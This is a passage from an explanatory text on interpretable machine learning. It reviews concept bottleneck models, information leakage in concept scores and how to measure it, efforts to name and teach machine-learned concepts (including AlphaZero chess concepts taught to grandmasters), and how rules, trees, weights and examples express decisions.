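| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the scene type with the highest score, given the participant's marks, was the model's answer.)

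With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts in the picture, and their predictions were no better. Even the short list had only a small advantage over examples. When participants chose how to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit rests on these preferences, since nobody in the study had to recognise more than 32 concepts. The results in the table support a limit closer to eight.

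The same researchers found that such explanations can use concepts that are harder to learn than the scene they explain. An explanation that gives "toilet" and "shower" as reasons for "bathroom" suggests that the model recognised the objects and inferred the room from them. The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could learn each concept from the output of a standard image network. On a scale where higher means easier to learn, the bathroom scored 43.3, the toilet 39.9, the shower 18.8 and the bathtub 11.1. For all ten scene types they examined, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself.

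If a network recognizes bathrooms more easily than bathtubs, it is unlikely to use the bathtub to recognize the bathroom. An explanation that cites the bathtub may instead reflect that the two tend to occur together. People may well reason from the tub to the room, so the explanation could match their reasoning but misdescribe the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer they explain. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

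### Where concepts come from

Designers can gather candidate concepts from experts through interviews, think-aloud studies and past decisions, then keep those that help predict the outcome. Readers are likely to recognise these concepts. However, labelling every training example with every concept takes a lot of work, and experts may not think of everything useful. Even "smoking status" has many variants, such as whether a patient has quit.

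Software can help search for concepts and leave the choice to an expert. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) worked on models that first predict a few concepts and then use only those to predict the answer. Their program generates many possible concept sets, discards those that predict poorly, and picks a few varied sets from the rest. An expert can accept one concept and ask for others that would complete the set. They tested the program on hospital records with five concepts they had defined themselves, such as a heart rate beyond a safe threshold. The program found four of the five without being given them, but missed blood pressure. No expert took part, so it remains unclear how often one would find an acceptable concept among the proposals.

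A language model can also propose concepts, and it can do the labelling too. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use one to improve a small set of concepts step by step:

1. The language model writes short phrases describing each case and suggests an initial set of concepts as questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
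2. The program removes one concept and uses a random part of the data, such as half, to find which phrases best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
3. The language model reads those phrases, proposes replacement concepts and answers the new questions for every case.
4. The program uses the rest of the data to decide whether to accept a replacement, and then repeats the process with another concept.

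In its simplest form, the probability of accepting a replacement is

α = min(1, P(held-out outcomes | new set) / P(held-out outcomes | old set))

The program always accepts a new set of concepts that makes the held-out outcomes more probable. If the new set makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. The language model can suggest a bad concept without much harm, because the program will usually reject it based on the data.

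Feng and colleagues tried this on 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated language model, and didn't tell it that the labels were species. Its concepts gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a model built from 312 features that people had defined and labelled. The confidence intervals overlap widely, which suggests that the machine-proposed concepts did about as well as the human-defined features. With more data, the search also moved away from useless concepts such as "sharp beaks", which every species in one of the groups had.

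The researchers also asked clinicians about the concepts, because a concept can predict well without making sense to people. They had used the method to add concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return. Four clinicians rated the concepts' clinical relevance from 1 to 3. The method's concepts averaged 2.5, while those of the other methods and the hospital's original features averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked concepts such as substance dependence, which the hospital's tables rarely recorded. These ratings suggest that the concepts were meaningful to clinicians, but don't establish that clinicians use them to judge a patient's risk. A reader can also see that the language model's answer for substance dependence was "yes" and check it against the notes, but can't see how the model produced it.

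Designers can build a new model around concepts supplied by experts or language models. To explain an existing model, researchers can look inside it for concepts and try to name them. One approach starts with a human concept and tests whether the network's internal activity predicts it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) applied this test to the program AlphaZero. Although AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing human games, its internal activity accurately predicted many human chess concepts.

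*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) later studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's stronger play. An explanation in familiar chess terms could therefore describe the early processing well but miss much of what makes the moves good.

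The opposite approach starts with a part of the network and then looks for a name for it. A method called NetDissect shows the network images in which people have labelled the objects, and names each artificial neuron after the label that best matches its activity. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to name 123 neurons twice, each time with a different collection of images. For 60 of them, the two names were very different. One neuron was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The network was the same, so at least one name in each such pair was misleading. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those on which the network was trained. It also makes sense to test each name on images that were not used to choose it.

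### New words for machine concepts

Some of these naming failures may occur because people have no word for what the network has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They argue that people assume too much about a concept when it has a familiar name. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentimentₘ", with the m for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

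Hewitt and colleagues think it would be too cumbersome to describe everything in existing words, though they accept that it may be possible with enough of them. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also think the gap is likely to widen as models gain superhuman abilities, because such models do things that people don't yet know how to do.

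One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data consists of prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

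Two of the three experiments each taught Gemma, a language model from Google, a new word for a human concept. The first word stood for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the length limits in the test without this word, but many more of its responses met them with it. The second word stood for variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

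The third experiment ran in the other direction and is the most relevant to explanations. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word "goodₘ" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely goodₘ" tiramisu recipe, they got an effusive one. When they asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" one, Gemma refused, replying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. It often gave refusals its lowest scores. Over 50 responses of each kind, its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely goodₘ" and 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ".

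This shows that the word captured something about Gemma's preferences. People still had to read examples to work out what that was, and the experiment didn't test whether they could then predict Gemma's scores. New words also make more work for readers, as Lage and colleagues' results on newly defined concepts suggest. A specialist who meets the same machine concept every day may find a new word worth learning, but someone who receives a single letter about a loan probably won't.

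### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

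They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for the v with the smallest total size that met the condition

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a weaker line. The inequality means that the concept had to be at least as strong at every step of the plan AlphaZero chose as at the same step of the plan it rejected. For concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Keeping v small removes information irrelevant to the concept.

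This produced many candidates, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did when trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how well patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining v. They kept the concepts that the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

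Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions, and finally tried about four new positions per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody named the concepts or told the grandmasters which one a position illustrated.

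All four improved. The first went from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, the second from 4 to 7, and the third from 3 to 5. The fourth, who had a slightly larger set, went from 6 to 7. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

One position shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. On this concept, the player's score rose from none of four positions to two.

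With four players and a handful of positions per concept, chance differences in the positions' difficulty could account for some of the gains. The players may also have learned more generally to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely in players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers made that comparison for the student networks but describe none for the grandmasters.

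Even the researchers found it hard to say what the positions for one concept had in common. The grandmasters could learn from examples because they were exceptionally good at spotting patterns and spent a long time on each position. Examples were enough to teach them, but a written explanation needs a way to refer to its features. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, and that other fields may need new language before people can learn from machines.

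## Testing whether the chosen features are sufficient

An explanation's features can leave out something the decision depends on, even if each one is clear and relevant. A birdwatcher who knows only a bird's size and wing colour will confuse many species, however well he understands those two features. Researchers can test whether a set of features is sufficient by building a model that decides from those features alone and seeing how well it performs.

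### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model applies this idea to inputs such as photographs, in which something first has to recognise the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and a general recipe, although researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals a decade earlier. The model has two parts. The encoder, g, takes the input x and gives a score to each human-named concept, such as how likely it is that the bird has black wings. The predictor, f, works out the answer from those scores alone:

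ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats mark the model's estimates of the true concepts c and the true answer y. The scores are the bottleneck because anything in the photograph that affects the answer has to pass through them.

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to recognise the concepts, and the predictor separately learns to work out the answer from the true concepts.
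- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, so it can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the model distort the concepts if that improves its answers.

They tried all three on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was telling apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes.

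| Training | Error in knee grades | Error in bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

(The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.)

Using only the ten concepts cost no accuracy on the knees. On the birds it cost between two and seven percentage points.

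The design also lets a user correct the model. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change that score, and the predictor then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with a program that supplied the true values. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its predictor was trained on true concept values. But corrections slightly worsened a joint model trained with λ at only 0.01, whose scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

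### Completeness

A set of concepts is complete if nothing else in the input would help someone who already knows the concepts to predict the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here X is the input, Y is the answer and C is the set of true concepts. The expression is a conditional mutual information. It equals the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known, minus the uncertainty that remains once the input is also known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin.

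Suppose the input shows two independent fair coin flips, A and B, each either 1 or 0. The answer is yes only if both are 1, and the only concept is A. If A is 0, the answer must be no, so no uncertainty remains. If A is 1, the answer depends entirely on B, so one bit remains. Each case comes up half the time, so the average uncertainty is half a bit. Seeing the whole input would remove that uncertainty, so I(Y; X | C) is 0.5. The best possible guesser that sees only A is always right when A is 0 and right half the time when A is 1, for an accuracy of 75%. Adding B as a second concept removes the remaining uncertainty and raises the accuracy to 100%.

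Completeness depends on whose answers Y records. Debt share and missed payments are complete for the loan officer's decisions, but not for the decisions of the bank's model, which also uses income and the age of the car. A set of features can also be complete without being the set a person uses. A blood test might predict a doctor's diagnoses perfectly even if she makes them by listening to the patient's chest.

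Nobody can calculate I(Y; X | C) exactly for photographs, so researchers compare accuracies instead. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22, and the concepts in a dataset of 50 kinds of animal from 85 to 9. A simple classifier given the true concepts identified every bird and animal from the full sets, but 84.9% of the birds and 76.2% of the animals from the smaller sets.

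The perfect scores are partly due to how researchers prepared the data. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having them. This gives each species its own fixed pattern of concepts, which makes the full set complete by construction. In real cases, the members of a class rarely share such a fixed pattern.

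A more common check is to compare a concept model with an ordinary network that works directly from the photograph. On the animals, the ordinary network reached 92.5%, so the photographs contained information that the nine concepts lacked. But a weak network can make an incomplete set of concepts look complete. On the birds, the network reached only 64.8%, below what the classifier achieved with 22 true concepts, so someone who compared only those two figures would have wrongly concluded that the 22 concepts were enough.

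### How concept scores leak

Leakage is information that a model's concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. In the coin example, suppose the model's only concept is still A, but its score for A can be any number from 0 to 1. A reader takes a score above 0.5 to mean that A is 1. The predictor answers yes if the score is above 0.75.

| A | B | Score for A | What the reader concludes | Model's answer | Correct answer |
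|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | A is 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | A is 1 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | A is 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | A is 0 | No | No |

The score always identifies A correctly and the model always gives the right answer, but A alone can support an accuracy of only 75%. The other 25 points come from B, which the model encodes in the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. In the first two rows, the reader sees the same explanation with opposite answers. A reader who also sees the numbers will probably take 0.6 to mean lower confidence about A.

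Even an accurate correction can then make the model's answer wrong. In the second row, a user who knows that A is 1 might raise the score from 0.6 to 1. The model would incorrectly change its answer to yes.

Ordinary training does not prevent leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each score to predict its concept, but not to exclude other information. A score could in principle encode the entire photograph and still meet this requirement. When the concepts are incomplete, joint training encourages leakage because the extra information improves the answers.

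### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the coin example, Λ is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The figures that Marcou and colleagues report allow a rough calculation for real photographs. They tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single score and so has plenty of room for leakage. It identified 91.9% of the animals, against 76.2% for the classifier that received the nine true concepts, which makes Λ about 0.16. (A better classifier might have raised the bound and lowered this figure.)

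On the birds, the same kind of model reached 64.8%, well below the bound of 84.9%, so Λ is zero. Yet it beat a model limited to yes-or-no scores for the same 22 concepts by 17 points, and leakage probably accounts for much of that gap. Λ detects leakage only when the leakage lifts a model above the bound, and a model that often misrecognises the concepts may stay below the bound even with leakage. A Λ of zero is therefore weak evidence against leakage, although a positive Λ is good evidence for it.

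Another measure looks at the scores directly. *Concept-task leakage*, in the version that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, I(ĉ; y) is how much of it the model's score removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true concept removes. In the coin example, the total is 0.81 bits. The true concept, A, removes 0.31 bits and the leaky score removes all 0.81, so CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how well two scores predict each other with how well the true concepts do.

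A low value on these measures can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four kinds of concept model. One had almost no leakage, with a CTL of 0.002 against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its low scores therefore gave no information about how it reached its answer.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses two behavioural tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a ship might carry the concepts of a horse, and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so a model that depends on its concepts should do no better than chance. On photographs in 100 categories, a model with yes-or-no concept scores fell to 1% accuracy, which is exactly chance. A "label-free" model, whose concept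 scores come from a program that rates how well images match phrases, still got 65% right, about the same as with correct labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on what its concepts were called.

The second test replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should raise accuracy or at least not lower it. The yes-or-no model's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. The label-free model's accuracy on an easier set of ten categories fell from 87% to 78% after Park replaced 50 of the 143 concept scores. That model has no natural "yes" or "no" value to insert, so Park used the average score of training images with the same label. This crude substitution may explain some of the fall, but the shuffling test gave a consistent result.

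### The dispute over benign leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts. Almudévar and colleagues give two reasons. If a score contains more than its concept, the concept's name doesn't fully explain the score. Changing the score may also change the hidden information, so correcting it no longer tests the effect of the concept alone.

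Their solution adds a training penalty that pulls a score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the coin example, this would push 0.9 and 0.6 together until the predictor could no longer distinguish them. To test this, they withheld some attributes from the concept set and measured the percentage by which the model's internal scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes. On one set of object images, the reduction was 35% for a standard network, 28% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0% for the strictest version of their own model.

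In the same experiment, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that gave little indication of it. The ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, and the strictest version 24.9%, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from information outside its named concepts. On the birds, where the concepts were much more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5% with the strictest version.

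Almudévar and colleagues accept such losses because they show that the model has stopped using hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this standard would make concept models useless for most real tasks. Concept sets that people have labelled are usually incomplete, and automatically discovered sets seem to be too, since models that use them are still less accurate than ordinary networks. If a model has to be accurate with incomplete concepts, the missing information must reach the answer by some other route.

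On this view, leakage is benign if it satisfies sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. In the coin example, the model would store A in one number and B in another, so a user could correct A without disturbing B. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when it receives all the true concepts.

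The main experiment used the bird dataset with 22 of the 112 concepts. One model's predictor learned only from the true yes-or-no values of the concepts, which prevented most leakage. The other model had the new penalty and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers that could carry any information to the predictor.

| | Little leakage | Side channel and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in naming the species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
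| Concept recognition (ROC-AUC, where 100% is perfect) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The model with the side channel recognised the concepts about as well, and it gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the side-channel model shared only 2.0, and corrections barely helped it.

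These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing about explanations. The overlap shows that the two models gave most weight to the same concepts, but 500 small weights can still matter a great deal together, and evidently did, since accuracy rose by 26 points. A reader who sees only the 22 concepts cannot tell which answers depended on the rest.

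A faithful explanation must account for why a model gave its answer, which is different from explaining why an answer is correct. If a model receives only A, then A fully explains the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, but A can't explain why the correct answer is no when B is 0. In a leaky model, the concepts don't fully explain the model's answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete, but this confuses the two kinds of explanation.

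*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage about the answer if the concepts are incomplete and designers control the leakage, but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. For example, a score for "red" that also reveals whether a fruit is edible makes both concepts harder to interpret.

Later in 2026, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found a gap in the case for benign leakage. They proved that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while correcting a score to its true value still makes the model's error arbitrarily large. The predictor has learned to combine the side channel with the encoder's scores, including the mistaken ones. A correction changes the score but not the side channel, so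 the predictor may receive a combination that did not occur in training.

A proof that such cases exist doesn't show that they are common, so the group also tested models on real photographs. They sampled 80 different sets of 50 concepts describing the birds, trained models with side channels, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models ended up better on average once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than before any correction. This matters because a busy user might correct three concepts but probably not all 50.

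Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error during training, cut the share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was also small in most cases. The largest increase in the models' error averaged 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both. Models trained with neither penalty had an error 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections than at the start. Training can therefore make leakage much safer for users who correct the model, but about half of the correction orders still include a step that leaves the model with slightly more error than it started with.

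Marcou and colleagues tried to fix the side channel. Their model learns how its unnamed numbers vary with the concepts, and updates them when a user corrects a concept. Its accuracy with 22 bird concepts was 68.2%, rising to more than 90% when it was given the true values of all the concepts. With 20 numbers in the side channel, the model responded to corrections even without Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. When the side channel had 500 numbers and there was no penalty, corrections barely changed accuracy, because the predictor could get nearly all the information required for its prediction from the side channel.

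### What each remedy does to the explanation

A designer who finds that a concept set is incomplete can add concepts, add a side channel, or keep the set and accept lower accuracy. If the designer adds concepts or keeps the set, restricting concept scores to yes or no (known as using hard concepts) makes leakage much more difficult. The bird figures below come from Marcou and colleagues.

| Approach | Accuracy on the coins | Accuracy on the birds | What the reader gets |
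|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing concepts, all hard | 100% | 69.6% (112 concepts) | Every concept behind the answer, in a longer list |
| Add a side channel | 100% | 68.2% (22 concepts) | The named concepts and an unnamed remainder |
| Keep the hard concepts and accept lower accuracy | 75% | 47.9% (22 concepts) | Every concept behind a less accurate answer |
| Let the scores leak | 100% | 64.8% (22 concepts) | The named concepts, with no sign of what else counted |

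Adding concepts gives the best explanation if only a few are missing. For the coins, the reader would learn that A is 1 and B is 0, so the answer is no. But somebody has to label the new concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that readers miss more concepts as the list grows. A designer can show only the most important ones, but then the explanation is incomplete again, even though the model's set of concepts is complete.

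The concepts that contribute most to a model's decision may also be odd ones. Park lists the top eight for a model that identified a rose-breasted grosbeak. Five were features the bird lacked, such as a solid belly pattern or an all-purpose bill. The list included a multi-coloured breast but not the red patch that a birdwatcher would look for. The concepts were sufficient to identify the bird, but few people would use them to do so.

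With a side channel, an honest explanation of the same coin flip would be that A is 1 and that something unlisted made the answer no. The reader can check only A. Koh and colleagues warned early on that a side channel can also interfere with corrections, because it may carry its own version of the concept the user has just changed. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit how much their model relies on its side channel and measure how far its answers depend on the concepts. Readers need that measurement for their own case, because a side channel that has little effect on average may still have decided the answer they received.

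Hard concepts are either 0 or 1, so a model can't use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 to carry extra information, as the coin model did. A model could still encode information about the other coin in A by reporting A as 1 only when both coins are 1, but a simple test of concept accuracy would show that it was wrong about A a quarter of the time. When the set of concepts is complete, using hard concepts need not reduce accuracy much. In Park's tests on all 112 bird concepts, a hard model reached 67.3% and a model with graded scores 67.5%. Park's own hard model, which also learns which concepts tend to occur together, reached 72.4%. However, hard concepts hide uncertainty, because a faint shadow that might be a bone spur looks the same in the explanation as an obvious spur.

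Even a hard bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to answer. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which researchers covered the parts of images that showed particular concepts, and the models still predicted some of those concepts. A model might recognise a crow by its general appearance and infer the black wings from that, much as the image network in the previous section recognised bathrooms more easily than bathtubs. An explanation that goes from black wings to crow would then reverse the order of the model's steps.

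The remaining option is to accept lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga struggles to see why anyone would choose a model without leakage over a more accurate one that responds equally well to corrections. That seems right for a birdwatcher who can check the answer in a field guide. But US rules require a lender to give a refused applicant the actual reasons, and the lender doesn't know what those reasons were if a side channel or a leaky score changed the decision.

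## Combining features with rules, weights or examples

A complete set of features doesn't show how they lead to the decision. An explanation can combine features using weights, rules in several arrangements, or comparisons with past cases. Each form can express some decisions briefly and others only at great length, if at all. For example, two short rules reproduce the loan officer's decisions, but no points formula based on debt share and missed payments does.

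### What each form can express

Suppose a patient should be taking exactly one of two blood thinners, because she risks a clot with neither and a bleed with both. A system could give each drug a weight, add up the weights of the drugs she takes, and approve the prescription if the total reaches a cut-off. No choice of weights and cut-off gets every case right. Taking neither drug scores zero and must be rejected, so the cut-off has to be above zero. Each drug alone must reach the cut-off, so the two together score at least twice the cut-off, and the system approves the dangerous combination. If all four possibilities are equally likely, a weighted sum can be right at most 75% of the time.

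High accuracy can hide this failure. If only 1% of patients take both drugs, a system that approves everyone who takes at least one is right 99% of the time, but all its errors are dangerous.

A decision tree gets all four cases right. Each step in a tree is a question, and each answer leads either to another question or to a decision, at an end point called a leaf. In this tree, the first question is about the first drug and both answers lead to a question about the second, so there are four leaves.

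Some decisions are simple to express with weights but need a large tree. Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when a patient has at least three of five signs, such as high blood pressure and a large waist. Five weights of one point each and a cut-off of three express this exactly. In a tree, a path can end only once three signs are known to be present or three are known to be absent. The third present sign can come at the third question in one way, at the fourth in three ways and at the fifth in six, which makes ten leaves for "yes". There are ten more for "no", so the tree has 20 leaves, whatever the order of the questions.

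Rules can also form an ordered list, in which the reader stops at the first rule that applies. The loan officer's procedure is a list of two rules, with approval as the default. Order saves space because each rule can rely on the earlier ones having failed. With the five signs labelled A to E, seven rules and a default are enough for metabolic syndrome. The list could begin:

1. If A, B and C are all present, yes.
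2. If A, B and C are all absent, no.
3. If D and E are both present, yes.

The third rule is correct only because anyone who reaches it has at least one of the first three signs. A doctor who saw that rule alone would diagnose patients who have only two signs.

An "or of ands" formula avoids this problem. It lists combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough, so each can be read as a rule that is true on its own. The prescription is right if the patient takes the first drug and not the second, or the second and not the first. The formula for metabolic syndrome needs ten combinations of three signs each.

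A format based on examples stores past cases and gives a new case the answer of the most similar stored case. In *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020) measured the format's size by the smallest number of stored cases that gives every answer correctly. Two are enough for metabolic syndrome, a patient with all five signs and a patient with none. Anyone with three or more signs differs from the first patient in at most two signs and from the second in at least three.

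The prescription needs all four possible cases as examples, so the examples only list the answers. *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (Anthony, 2026) gives the general reason. If two cases differ in a single yes-or-no feature and have opposite answers, a format that stores one must also store the other, since no third case could be closer to either than they are to each other. In the prescription example, changing either drug always reverses the answer.

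Small changes to a rule can also greatly change the number of examples needed. By Anthony's formula, "at least two of five signs" requires five real cases, whereas a weighted sum needs only a lower cut-off. Two cases would be enough if the designer could invent them, for example a patient with no signs and one with 60% of every sign. But no doctor has met a patient with 60% of every sign, and examples appeal mainly because they are familiar.

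| Form | Exactly one of two | At least three of five | Human strategy it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and a cut-off | Impossible (75% at best) | 5 equal weights | Weighing pros and cons |
| Decision tree | 4 leaves | 20 leaves | Asking questions that depend on earlier answers |
| Ordered rules | 2 rules and a default | 7 rules and a default are enough | Going down a checklist until something settles the matter |
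| "Or of ands" | 2 combinations | 10 combinations | Recognising any of several telling patterns |
| Real past cases | 4 cases | 2 cases | Remembering a similar case |

The last column gives only a starting guess, which the designer still has to check against a record of how the intended readers reason.

### The length of a reason for one decision

Someone who wants to understand a single decision may not need the whole formula. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) looks for short sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The paper counts a family of models as interpretable only if every decision its models make has a sufficient reason within the same fixed length limit.

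Any three of the five signs are enough to diagnose metabolic syndrome. A decision tree may still test all five when a patient has the first, third and fifth signs but not the second and fourth. An explanation that prints this path will include the two absent signs, which made no difference to the diagnosis. Cooper and colleagues point out that every tree for this kind of majority rule has at least one path that tests every feature.

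Decisions made by weighted sums or ordered lists can require very long reasons. If a "yes" requires at least 51 of 101 features to be present, any reason for it has to include 51 of them. If a loan officer applied 20 tests instead of two, he could explain a refusal by citing one failed test, but to explain an approval he would have to say the applicant passed all 20.

Guaranteeing a short reason for every decision restricts what a model can do. Cooper and colleagues proved that if no decision needs a reason longer than k yes-or-no features, an "or of ands" formula with at most kᵏ combinations can express all the "yes" decisions. For k = 3 the limit is 27, even if the model has a thousand features. A designer who guarantees reasons of at most three features for every decision is therefore choosing a fairly simple model. Shallow trees can provide this guarantee, and Cooper and colleagues found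 another family of formulas that also can, with accuracy competitive with that of trees on various datasets.

Explaining a decision can take more information than saying how to reverse it. Explaining why the prescription was approved requires mentioning both drugs, but changing either one reverses the decision. The gap is larger when the decision depends on whether an even number of features is present. Explaining it then requires naming every feature, but changing any one of them reverses it. The opposite can't happen, because if k features are enough to explain every decision, changing at most k is enough to reverse any of them.

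### Early experiments on complexity

These counts measure a formula's size but not how hard it is to read. In an early attempt to measure difficulty, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They showed participants "or of ands" rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, and asked them to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could not rely on what they already knew.

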